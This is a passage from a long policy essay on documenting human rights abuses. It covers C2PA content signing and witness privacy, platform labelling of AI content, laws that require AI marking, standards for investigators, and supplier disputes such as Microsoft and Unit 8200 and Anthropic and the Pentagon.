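### Apps made for evidence

Human rights groups built their own camera apps before phone makers took an interest. Users of eyeWitness to Atrocities, which the International Bar Association launched in 2015, film with the app instead of the phone's normal camera. The app records the time and a hash of the footage, and works out the location from satellites, phone masts and nearby Wi-Fi networks. Users can then send the footage to a secure server, where the organisation documents its chain of custody. They don't have to give their names.

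The app has a modest record in court. In September 2018 a military court in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, convicted two commanders of the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel militia, of crimes against humanity for attacks on villages in 2012. Investigators had used eyeWitness to take photographs for the case, but they took them well after the attacks, so the pictures showed the aftermath and not the killings. The court also had witnesses, so it is hard to say how much the app contributed. The defendants were also rebels, and a Congolese military court had less reason to resist convicting them than convicting its own army's officers.

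ProofMode, developed by the Guardian Project with WITNESS, is less centralised. It creates a separate proof file for each photo or video, containing a hash, a signature and readings from the phone, and lets the user decide who receives it. The code is open, so a defence expert can inspect it. No conviction comparable to the one in Bukavu has been linked to ProofMode. The user also bears more of the risk, because soldiers who seize the phone before the user has shared anything take both the video and the proof.

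Both apps suit people who expect to document abuses, such as trained monitors and lawyers. The bystanders who filmed Alex Pretti's death had no reason to install one beforehand. The main advantage of building signatures into ordinary phone cameras is that bystanders can record signed footage without installing an app.

So far few cameras have signing built in. Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 and cameras by Nikon, Leica and Canon. The Pixel cost $799 at launch, and the cameras cost far more. gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026) reported in October that Apple was engaging with content authenticity efforts, which could eventually bring signing to many more phones. But Apple's phones are expensive too, and someone filming a raid in Darfur probably has a cheap or second-hand phone.

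News organisations can adopt signing sooner, since they can sign what they publish even if the camera didn't sign it. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, a report that discusses Ukraine's public broadcaster, 小寺 (2026) observes that people had hoped C2PA would expose fakes, but it now looks more valuable for proving that real footage is real. But a broadcaster's signature proves only that the broadcaster published the video, so it won't persuade viewers who think the broadcaster is lying. Similarly, many Iranians distrusted the photographs of Niloofar Square because a state-affiliated agency had distributed them.

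### What platforms do with the marks

A credential does little for the public if a platform deletes or hides it. In early 2026, for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
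|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

All the platforms except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025. Some failures began with the generators. Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to its own AI tool's output, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. When a generator did mark its output, labelling could work well. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* points out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models.

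These audits tested how platforms label AI output, whereas a witness needs a platform to keep the signature on a genuine video and show it to viewers. The results are still discouraging, because labelling a file already marked as synthetic is about the easiest task a platform could face, and as of March none of the five did it reliably. Until that changes, a witness who posts a signed video should keep the original and assume that the public copy has lost its signature.

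Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation decisions, examined an AI-generated video in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). A Facebook page posted the video on 15 June 2025, two days into the Israel-Iran war. It showed wrecked buildings with the words "Live now" and the name of the Israeli city of Haifa. The page claimed to be a news source and had 161,000 followers, but the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. The video had more than 700,000 views.

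Nearly every safeguard failed. Six users reported the post, but Meta's systems did not send their reports to a human reviewer. A classifier flagged it for outside fact-checkers the same day, but they had more material than they could review and never reached it. Agence France-Presse had meanwhile exposed a very similar video from TikTok. Meta could automatically add its basic "AI Info" label only to still images. For video, it relied on users to disclose using AI, which a page pretending to report live from Haifa had no reason to do.

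The Board ruled that Meta did not have to remove the post but should have given it a "High Risk AI" label. Some members thought a label was too weak unless Meta also reduced the post's reach. The Board also recommended that Meta attach Content Credentials and invisible watermarks to everything its AI tools produce, and show users any credentials that a post carries. Its ruling on the post is binding, but the recommendations are not.

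By then Meta had no video left to label. After the Board asked who ran the page, the company had investigated and disabled three accounts, which removed the page and the video. The page had been eligible to earn money from viewers. In this case, investigating the accounts did more than any provenance standard could have, and Meta could have done it on the first day.

### Exposing the person who films

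A hostile government may learn more from a more complete provenance record. C2PA's core standard doesn't require the name of the person filming, but optional extensions can add it, and software may collect names by default. In one scenario in WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, retold by Masnick (2026), a documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors insist on it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. She later wants to give a newsroom damning footage anonymously, but her software's credentials could identify her, even though she never used AI.

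A government may not need a name. The exact location of a video filmed from a window can point to one flat. If a phone signed all of its videos with the same certificate, police who seized it after one protest could connect its owner to footage from every other protest. (Google's Pixel 10 avoids this by using a different key for each picture.)

C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* replies that the standard requires no sensitive information and allows redaction, pseudonyms and anonymous signing. The signed claim contains a separate hash for each assertion, so an editing program can delete the location, for example, without invalidating the claim's signature. A new manifest records that something was removed. In one of C2PA's examples, a human rights organisation receives footage of police violence, verifies it, and removes the details of the person who filmed it before using it as evidence. This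 protects the witness only if the unredacted copy hasn't already spread and nobody can force the organisation to hand it over.

Someone who signs under a pseudonym can build a reputation over several years. But the pseudonym also links all of that person's videos, so a single mistake may reveal who made them all. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) considers stronger protection for a photographer who wants to show that she works for an agency such as Reuters. The agency could confirm that one of its photographers took the picture but not which one, so no government could compel it to name her. But no court could call her to testify either, and if one of the photographers forged a picture, the agency might struggle to find out who had done it.

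People disagree about whether media should carry its creator's name by default. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that some users want creators' names attached permanently, to assert their rights over their work, while others do not want to be identifiable at all. Attaching names by default may suit a wedding photographer, but it could lead to a protester being imprisoned.

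Making every feature opt-in would best protect privacy, but most people never change their settings, so most bystanders' videos would remain unsigned. It seems better for phones to sign each video by default with a hash, a time and proof that a camera recorded it, and to add a name or location only if the user asks. WITNESS has pressed for protections like these from inside C2PA, and its *Human Rights In Standards* (2025) describes that work as an attempt to embed human rights in a technical specification. However, the specification can only permit a safe design, and the company that makes the filmmaker's software decides whether to request her name.

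### When unsigned footage looks suspicious

WITNESS has also warned of a "great digital divide" between media with provenance and media without it. C2PA says it doesn't intend to create a two-tier system, but its FAQ answer on whether to distrust media without Content Credentials begins with "Maybe".

Whether it is reasonable to distrust an unsigned video depends on how many genuine videos carry signatures. Suppose that a share $a$ of genuine videos do and that no fakes do. The lack of a signature then multiplies the odds that a video is genuine by

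$$\frac{P(\text{unsigned} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{unsigned} \mid \text{fake})} = \frac{1-a}{1}$$

A viewer might think a video is 75% likely to be genuine before checking whether it is signed. If 5% of genuine videos carry signatures, learning that this one doesn't lowers the probability only to 74%. If 90% do, it falls to 23%.

The trouble is that $a$ differs from place to place. Imagine that 90% of new videos in Germany carry signatures but only 2% of those from Sudan do. A German viewer who judges a Sudanese video by the standard of her own feed will put it at 23%, when the correct figure is still about 75%. Her mistake gets worse as adoption improves in rich countries, even though nothing in Sudan has changed. (All of these numbers are invented, and platforms that strip signatures would bring both countries' figures down.)

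This seems to me the more serious of the two objections, because good software design can let a witness turn off a feature that exposes her but can't supply one that her phone lacks. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms show the public only high-confidence results and clearly separate any weaker ones. That would prevent confusion, but it would also mean that a video signed on a cheap phone without a secure enclave might get little or no credit. They do call for research on how to stop people from discrediting genuine media that has no provenance.

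Some of the harm is avoidable. A platform can display a credential where one exists and show no label where one doesn't, instead of marking the video as unverified. A court can assess an unsigned video by its corroboration, as courts have always done. A rights group can sign an unsigned video when it receives it. The signature establishes what the video contained on that date, though it can't prove what happened before then.

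### The law in December 2026

Most of the new laws require AI companies to mark synthetic content, and few help people authenticate genuine footage. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026), and that extension has now expired. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

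The Act also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply, and the European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. But the Act doesn't apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service that built its own video generator for such purposes would not have to mark its videos under the Act.

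China requires visible labels on AI content that could mislead people and, since September 2025, hidden labels in the files. Its rules forbid anyone to remove the labels. Platforms must also flag content that they suspect is synthetic. A platform under government pressure could therefore attach such a warning to a genuine video of police beating a protester, and the false warning would look like routine compliance.

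India's government proposed in 2025 that labels should cover 10% of an image's area or of a recording's length. The final rules, in force since February 2026, dropped that figure but still require prominent labels and embedded identifiers. They also shortened the deadline for platforms to comply with official orders to remove unlawful material to three hours. Few platforms could investigate in that time whether an official was trying to suppress a real video.

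California's AI Transparency Act goes further than the others because it will also cover platforms and cameras. Its first duties took effect in August 2026, and SB 1000, which became law on 30 September, changed them. The text published by CalMatters (2026) removes the exemption for AI systems with a million or fewer monthly users. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still embed a hidden one as far as technically feasible. The hidden label gives the company, the system, the time and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free tool for reading it, which may not reveal personal information without the person's consent. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

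SB 1000 also requires the hidden label to record whether AI created or altered the content. That distinction would have helped with the Kuwaiti photograph. It might not have helped in Minneapolis, because the law exempts "minor modifications", which include sharpening. The software there invented parts of the picture, and a court might well decide that this is more than sharpening, but the text of the law is unclear.

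From January 2027 large platforms must detect provenance data that meets recognised standards, preserve it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. These include file-sharing services and messaging platforms that let someone reach more than 100 people at once, if they have over two million monthly users. The law therefore seems to cover Telegram, where much war footage first appears. If platforms comply, including outside California, this may be the most useful provision for witnesses in any of these laws, because it would stop the routine loss of signatures.

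Young and colleagues see a risk in the wording. Ordinary metadata also follows recognised standards, but anyone can edit it, so platforms might display false information about a video's origin alongside securely signed records. They want platforms to distinguish clearly between ordinary metadata and signed records.

Starting in January 2028, makers of phones, cameras and voice recorders produced for sale in California must give users the option of embedding provenance data. Leaving the choice to users takes account of the privacy objection. Someone with a cheap phone in Sudan or Myanmar will benefit only if manufacturers include the same feature in the models they sell there.

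## Rules for investigators, states and suppliers

California's law will bind platforms and phone makers. Other rules, many of them only proposals, would bind the people who investigate abuses, the governments that commit them, and the companies that supply both. An NGO can adopt a good rule immediately, but a government that tortures prisoners is unlikely to obey a code on the responsible use of software, so it matters who enforces each rule.

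### Standards for investigators

The most useful standard is for a person to confirm every AI finding before publication, to guard against false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking the 585 alerts in the invented example of destroyed villages would take about 98 hours, or a little over a week for two analysts. The check can become a formality, as it did for the Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each target. A rights group can reduce that risk by having reviewers judge each image before they see the software's score, and by mixing in some villages it knows are intact. The argument for this standard is based on the arithmetic of false alarms, since there seems to be no experiment comparing groups that follow it with groups that don't.

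A group that publishes a count produced with software should also publish the software's precision and recall, and how common the abuse was in the test sample. Amnesty did much of this for Darfur, but Human Rights Watch did not for Burkina Faso. Measuring error rates takes a few days and a hostile ministry will quote them, but that is better than the ministry finding errors the group never admitted were possible.

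Investigators who follow the Berkeley Protocol already preserve originals, and they should also preserve the original of anything they feed to an AI program, so that a defence expert can, for example, compare an interview recording with the machine's translation. They should also disclose which program they used and what it did, because "AI-assisted" could mean anything from checking spelling to generating a face. Forgione and Mahadinah point to two other sets of standards, the Leiden Guidelines on digital evidence (2022) and UNESCO's guidelines on AI in courtrooms (2025), but note that no universal legal framework exists. Judges can enforce such standards indirectly by giving careless work less weight.

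Human rights groups should not use AI to generate images of real abuses, even if they label them. In 2023 Amnesty's Norwegian branch illustrated posts about police violence during Colombia's 2021 protests with AI-generated pictures. One showed police dragging away a woman draped in a Colombian flag with its stripes in the wrong order. Amnesty had labelled the pictures and said it wanted to protect protesters from reprisals, but it withdrew them after objections from photojournalists and others. Photographers had taken risks to record the actual violence. Groups lose very little by giving up such images, because they can blur the faces in a genuine photograph or commission a drawing that nobody will mistake for one.

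Protecting victims' data takes more resources. In some places, services for survivors of sexual violence must refer every case to the police, so if a survivor talks to an archive, her account may reach officials without her consent. Forgione and Mahadinah add that AI companies reveal too little about how they handle governments' requests for data. They want groups to settle their policies on consent, data protection and cybersecurity, consult local victims' organisations, and assess the human rights risks before using AI. A group can also run a small model on its own computers so that testimony never reaches an AI company, though it will need a technician and may get poorer results.

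Some of this is already law. The EU's AI Act can apply to a project based outside the EU if people use its output in the EU, and a court may exclude evidence that investigators obtained by violating someone's privacy.

### Limits that governments accept

The AI Act also contains some of the strictest binding limits on biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their faces or other physical traits. Since February 2025 it has banned the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build databases, and software that infers people's religion or politics from biometric data. Police may use live face recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first.

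These limits could stop police from identifying a witness who is on the way to meet an investigator. But the Act's exemption for military and national security systems applies here too, so a government that calls its critics a security threat could easily argue that the ban does not apply. The rules are also looser for searching recorded footage after a protest.

Even a clear court ruling may change nothing. In 2019 Moscow police arrested Nikolay Glukhin, apparently after using face recognition to find him. He had ridden the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of another protester. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages. By then Russia was no longer a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and its parliament had voted to ignore new judgments.

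The Council of Europe, which produced that convention, has since drawn up a treaty on AI and human rights. Forgione and Mahadinah call it the first legally binding treaty of its kind for the Council's member states. Governments that ratify it must assess the risks of the AI they use and offer remedies to people it harms, which might help someone wrongly flagged by an ordinary police database. The treaty does not cover national defence, though, so it would not help a family bombed because of a target list. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

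The most ambitious proposal on targeting is a moratorium. In its briefing for UN talks in June 2026, Human Rights Watch asked states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they have rules on human control, data quality and traceability. It complained that the language in existing declarations on military AI is "high-level and abstract". The talks were informal, and armies that value the software's speed have little incentive to accept a moratorium.

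One of the group's narrower demands may be more achievable. It wants the speed and scale of such systems to stay within what their users can mentally handle. A rule could set a numerical limit. Reviewing each of the 37,000 names that officers say Lavender marked for an hour would occupy about 19 analysts for a year. That would slow a bombing campaign considerably, but a large army could supply that many analysts.

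A duty to log AI use would make it easier to find out who decided what. For each strike or arrest, the system would record the AI's score, the cutoff in force, who reviewed the case and for how long. Storing these records costs little, but someone outside the chain of command, such as a parliamentary inspector, should hold a copy in case the government deletes its own. Armies will object that logs reveal their methods, but the inspector could read them in confidence.

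An inquiry also needs a deadline, or it can drag on as the one into the Minab strike has. Congress could require an inquiry to publish its findings within a year unless a judge grants an extension. Investigators from outside the armed forces would take longer to learn how the systems work, but they would have less reason to settle for "human error" as the explanation.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

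Microsoft's terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians when Israel's Unit 8200 was storing Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. The unit reportedly began storing the calls in 2022, and by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). In May 2025, after an internal review, Microsoft said it believed it had kept its human rights commitments. Three news organisations published their investigation in August, and Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services on 25 September.

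Microsoft needed journalists' reporting to enforce the rule. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Smith (2025), told employees that the company had examined only its own business records because it does not read customers' content in such investigations. He acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not access. The promise not to read customers' files protects dissidents as well as spies, so Microsoft should probably keep it. But a supplier can see from its own bills that an intelligence agency is storing thousands of terabytes abroad, and can ask why without waiting for press reports.

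The cut-off probably did not stop the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Israeli military officials told local newspapers that they had backed up the data and that their operations were undamaged. They had reason to say this even if it was untrue, but seven weeks' warning gave them ample time to make a backup.

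Amazon may also be less free than Microsoft to refuse. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* describes the Nimbus contract, which forbids Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. It also requires them to tell Israel secretly if a foreign court orders them to hand over its data. By May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to the two companies, according to estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Microsoft, which had enforced its rule, thus lost business to competitors that had apparently agreed not to restrict Israel's use.

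Microsoft's decision had some effect inside the company. Globes reports that the head of its Israeli branch left after an investigation into how open the branch had been with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. In June 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promised stricter reviews before national security contracts, closer attention to conflict zones and a way for employees to raise concerns anonymously. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that nobody examined the data itself and that Microsoft's summary does not mention the departures in Israel.

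In a letter published in Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (October 2025), several rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend any business that contributes to grave abuses by Israeli authorities. Microsoft still sells other services to Israel's defence ministry, including software, cloud storage and AI tools such as translation. The ministry's contract is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes expects the new one to be smaller.

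### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic, the American company that makes it, insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In late February and early March 2026, President Trump and Defence Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. They told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

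Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for the company on all but one of its claims. She called the record justifying the government's actions "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), and found that officials had wanted to make an example of a company that criticised them. A Pentagon official replied that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the other statute was still in force.

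On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under that other statute. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

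The statute covers the risk that somebody will sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a system, and the judges disagreed about what "manipulate" means. The majority took it to mean controlling the system, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that ordinary contract terms could now get a supplier blacklisted. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but the majority's reading does seem to allow this.

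On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

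The Pentagon reasonably worries that a commander can't plan an operation around software that the supplier might withdraw halfway through. But the government was also trying to adopt Anthropic's newest model for cyber defence while it made this argument, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government also required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. A department may need time to change suppliers, but it is odd to rely for that long on one it considers a danger.

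Neither of Anthropic's limits would have protected the pupils in Minab. One covers surveillance of Americans. The other covers weapons that act without a human decision, whereas officials described the Maven system as helping people to choose targets. The limits also don't protect any other foreign population that an army watches, or bombs with human approval. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars for holding to them, a loss that few smaller suppliers could survive.

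### Export controls

A government can stop companies from equipping another government's police. In October 2019 the United States put 28 Chinese organisations on a trade blacklist over abuses in Xinjiang, including the region's police and the camera maker Hikvision. American exporters then needed a licence to supply them. Since 2021, EU governments have been able to require a licence even for surveillance technology that is not on the EU's export control list, if the buyer might use it for repression.

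These rules are binding, and exporters can be penalized for breaking them. But the American blacklist came two years after the mass arrests of 2017, and by then Chinese companies could make much of the equipment themselves. It is hard to tell whether the listing kept anyone out of detention. Export controls should work best on parts that only a few countries make, and worst on ordinary cameras and software that an engineer can copy.

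Export controls can hinder human rights work as well as reduce sales. A badly drafted control on surveillance technology could stop a rights group from sending forensic software to a partner abroad, or delay a security researcher who wants to warn an activist about spyware. Governments can avoid some of these problems by asking who the buyer is and how it intends to use the technology, though this takes more officials than checking a list of products.

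### Keeping images and videos available

In response to the restrictions on satellite images during the Iran war, Congress could extend the legal limits on shutter control orders to informal government requests and make companies disclose those requests. Governments that buy commercial images could also require in their contracts that the company release the images to the public after two weeks. Images of military bases might need a longer delay. The company might charge more for such a contract. A government at war could still exempt itself, but it would have to do so openly.

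Space agencies have supplied free satellite images after floods and earthquakes since 2000 under the International Charter on Space and Major Disasters. The charter does not cover wars. Extending it to mass killings would be difficult because its members include the Russian and Chinese space agencies.

A nonprofit could instead launch its own satellite. In March 2024 the Environmental Defense Fund, an American charity, launched MethaneSAT to measure methane leaks. The satellite cost about $88 million and stopped responding after 15 months. The same money would buy more than 290,000 images from Airbus at $300 each, but only for as long as Airbus was willing to sell them. An American charity would need the same kind of government licence as Planet, so a formal shutter control order would bind it too. But it would have no defence contracts to lose, so it could refuse informal requests from officials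 much more easily. One satellite would still pass over a given town too rarely to replace Planet's daily coverage.

A proposed sealed archive could preserve videos that platforms now delete before investigators see them. A platform that removes footage of an apparent atrocity would hide it from the public but keep the original file, with its upload time, for several years. Platforms in the United States already have a comparable duty to preserve, for a year, any child sexual abuse material they report.

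Preserving a file is of limited use if nobody can obtain it. The Gambia, which has accused Myanmar of genocide at the International Court of Justice, asked an American court to make Facebook hand over posts the company had removed from Myanmar officials' accounts. A magistrate judge ordered the disclosure in September 2021, but another judge overturned the order that December because American law protects the privacy of communications. A workable archive would need an exception to such laws for international courts. It would also need strict limits on who else could search it, because a government whose abuses appear in a video may want to find the person who filmed them.

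### Can an abusive state ignore them?

| Rule | Binding now? | How an abusive state could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' standards | Mostly not | It has nothing to escape, since they restrain only the investigators |
| EU limits on biometric surveillance | Yes, within the EU | Claim that a system serves only national security |
| Moratorium on AI targeting | No | Refuse to join |
| Logs and inquiries | Depends on national law | Delete the logs or never finish the inquiry |
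| Suppliers' usage policies | By contract | Change supplier, or refuse to sign |
| Export controls | Yes, for exporters | Buy elsewhere, or copy the product |
| Guaranteed release of satellite images | No | Persuade the supplier's own government to make an exception |
| Archives of removed videos | No | Cut the internet before anyone uploads the video |

An abusive state would find the last two rules hardest to evade, because someone abroad would apply them and hold the evidence. Blocking uploads also disrupts the state's own economy, whereas refusing to join a moratorium does it almost no harm. Logs would be harder to evade if a foreign supplier had to keep a sealed copy. Israel could still have moved its data to Amazon in 2025, but Microsoft would have kept a record of which AI services the unit had used and when. Suppliers that accepted this requirement would probably lose customers to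 those that refused, so it would work only if all the countries where the main cloud companies are based imposed it.

### Do the rules burden the wrong side?

A small rights group that adopts every standard described here will pay for reviewers, secure storage and legal advice, while the government it accuses can deny everything in one sentence. Even an NGO that follows the standards carefully can't force an army to open its files. These are fair objections to treating investigators' standards as the main response to state abuse.

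The expense of meeting the standards is a weaker objection to having them, because they protect people other than the government. A careless face match can endanger an innocent man, and a village listed by mistake can discredit survivors from the villages that belong on the list. The expense can also depend on the use. A group that uses software to decide which videos to watch first needs only a rough idea of its error rate, but it should meet every standard before it names a suspect. Courts and platforms should not reject a villager's video because the villager does not know the Berkeley Protocol.

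The people who will bear the burden could also help write the rules. At a UN meeting on AI governance in July, WITNESS (2026) asked governments to set up a working group on media authenticity that includes civil society from around the world. The proposal would not bind a hostile state either, but it might prevent a standard that only a laboratory in a rich country can meet.

### Should companies limit elected governments?

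If a software company's managers decide which wars or surveillance programmes their product may serve, they exercise power over public safety without answering to the public, because voters can remove a defence minister but not the head of a company. Berger thinks companies can be a useful check, but concedes that security agencies may stop relying on outside suppliers if suppliers often cut them off, and asks whether lawmakers should have a say in such decisions.

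One reply is that refusing to sell is different from governing, because a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from someone else, as Israel did. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement but used a rarely invoked security law. This reply is less convincing where only one or two companies can supply what an army needs, because a refusal then works like a veto.

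Elections also do not protect people who cannot vote in them, such as the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 stored on the Israeli government's orders. Berger argues that courts tend to defer to the executive on national security, and that an intelligence unit criticized for missing the attack of October 2023 had strong incentives to collect more. In such cases, a supplier may be the only outsider able to object.

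But companies have used the same freedom to withhold evidence, as Planet did when it stopped selling images of Gaza and Iran at Washington's request. If companies are free to refuse an army, they are likely to refuse investigators sometimes too. It would be safer for legislatures to set the basic limits, and for suppliers to publish any further limits before they sign a contract, along with how much notice they will give before cutting off service. A commander would then not lose a system in the middle of an operation.
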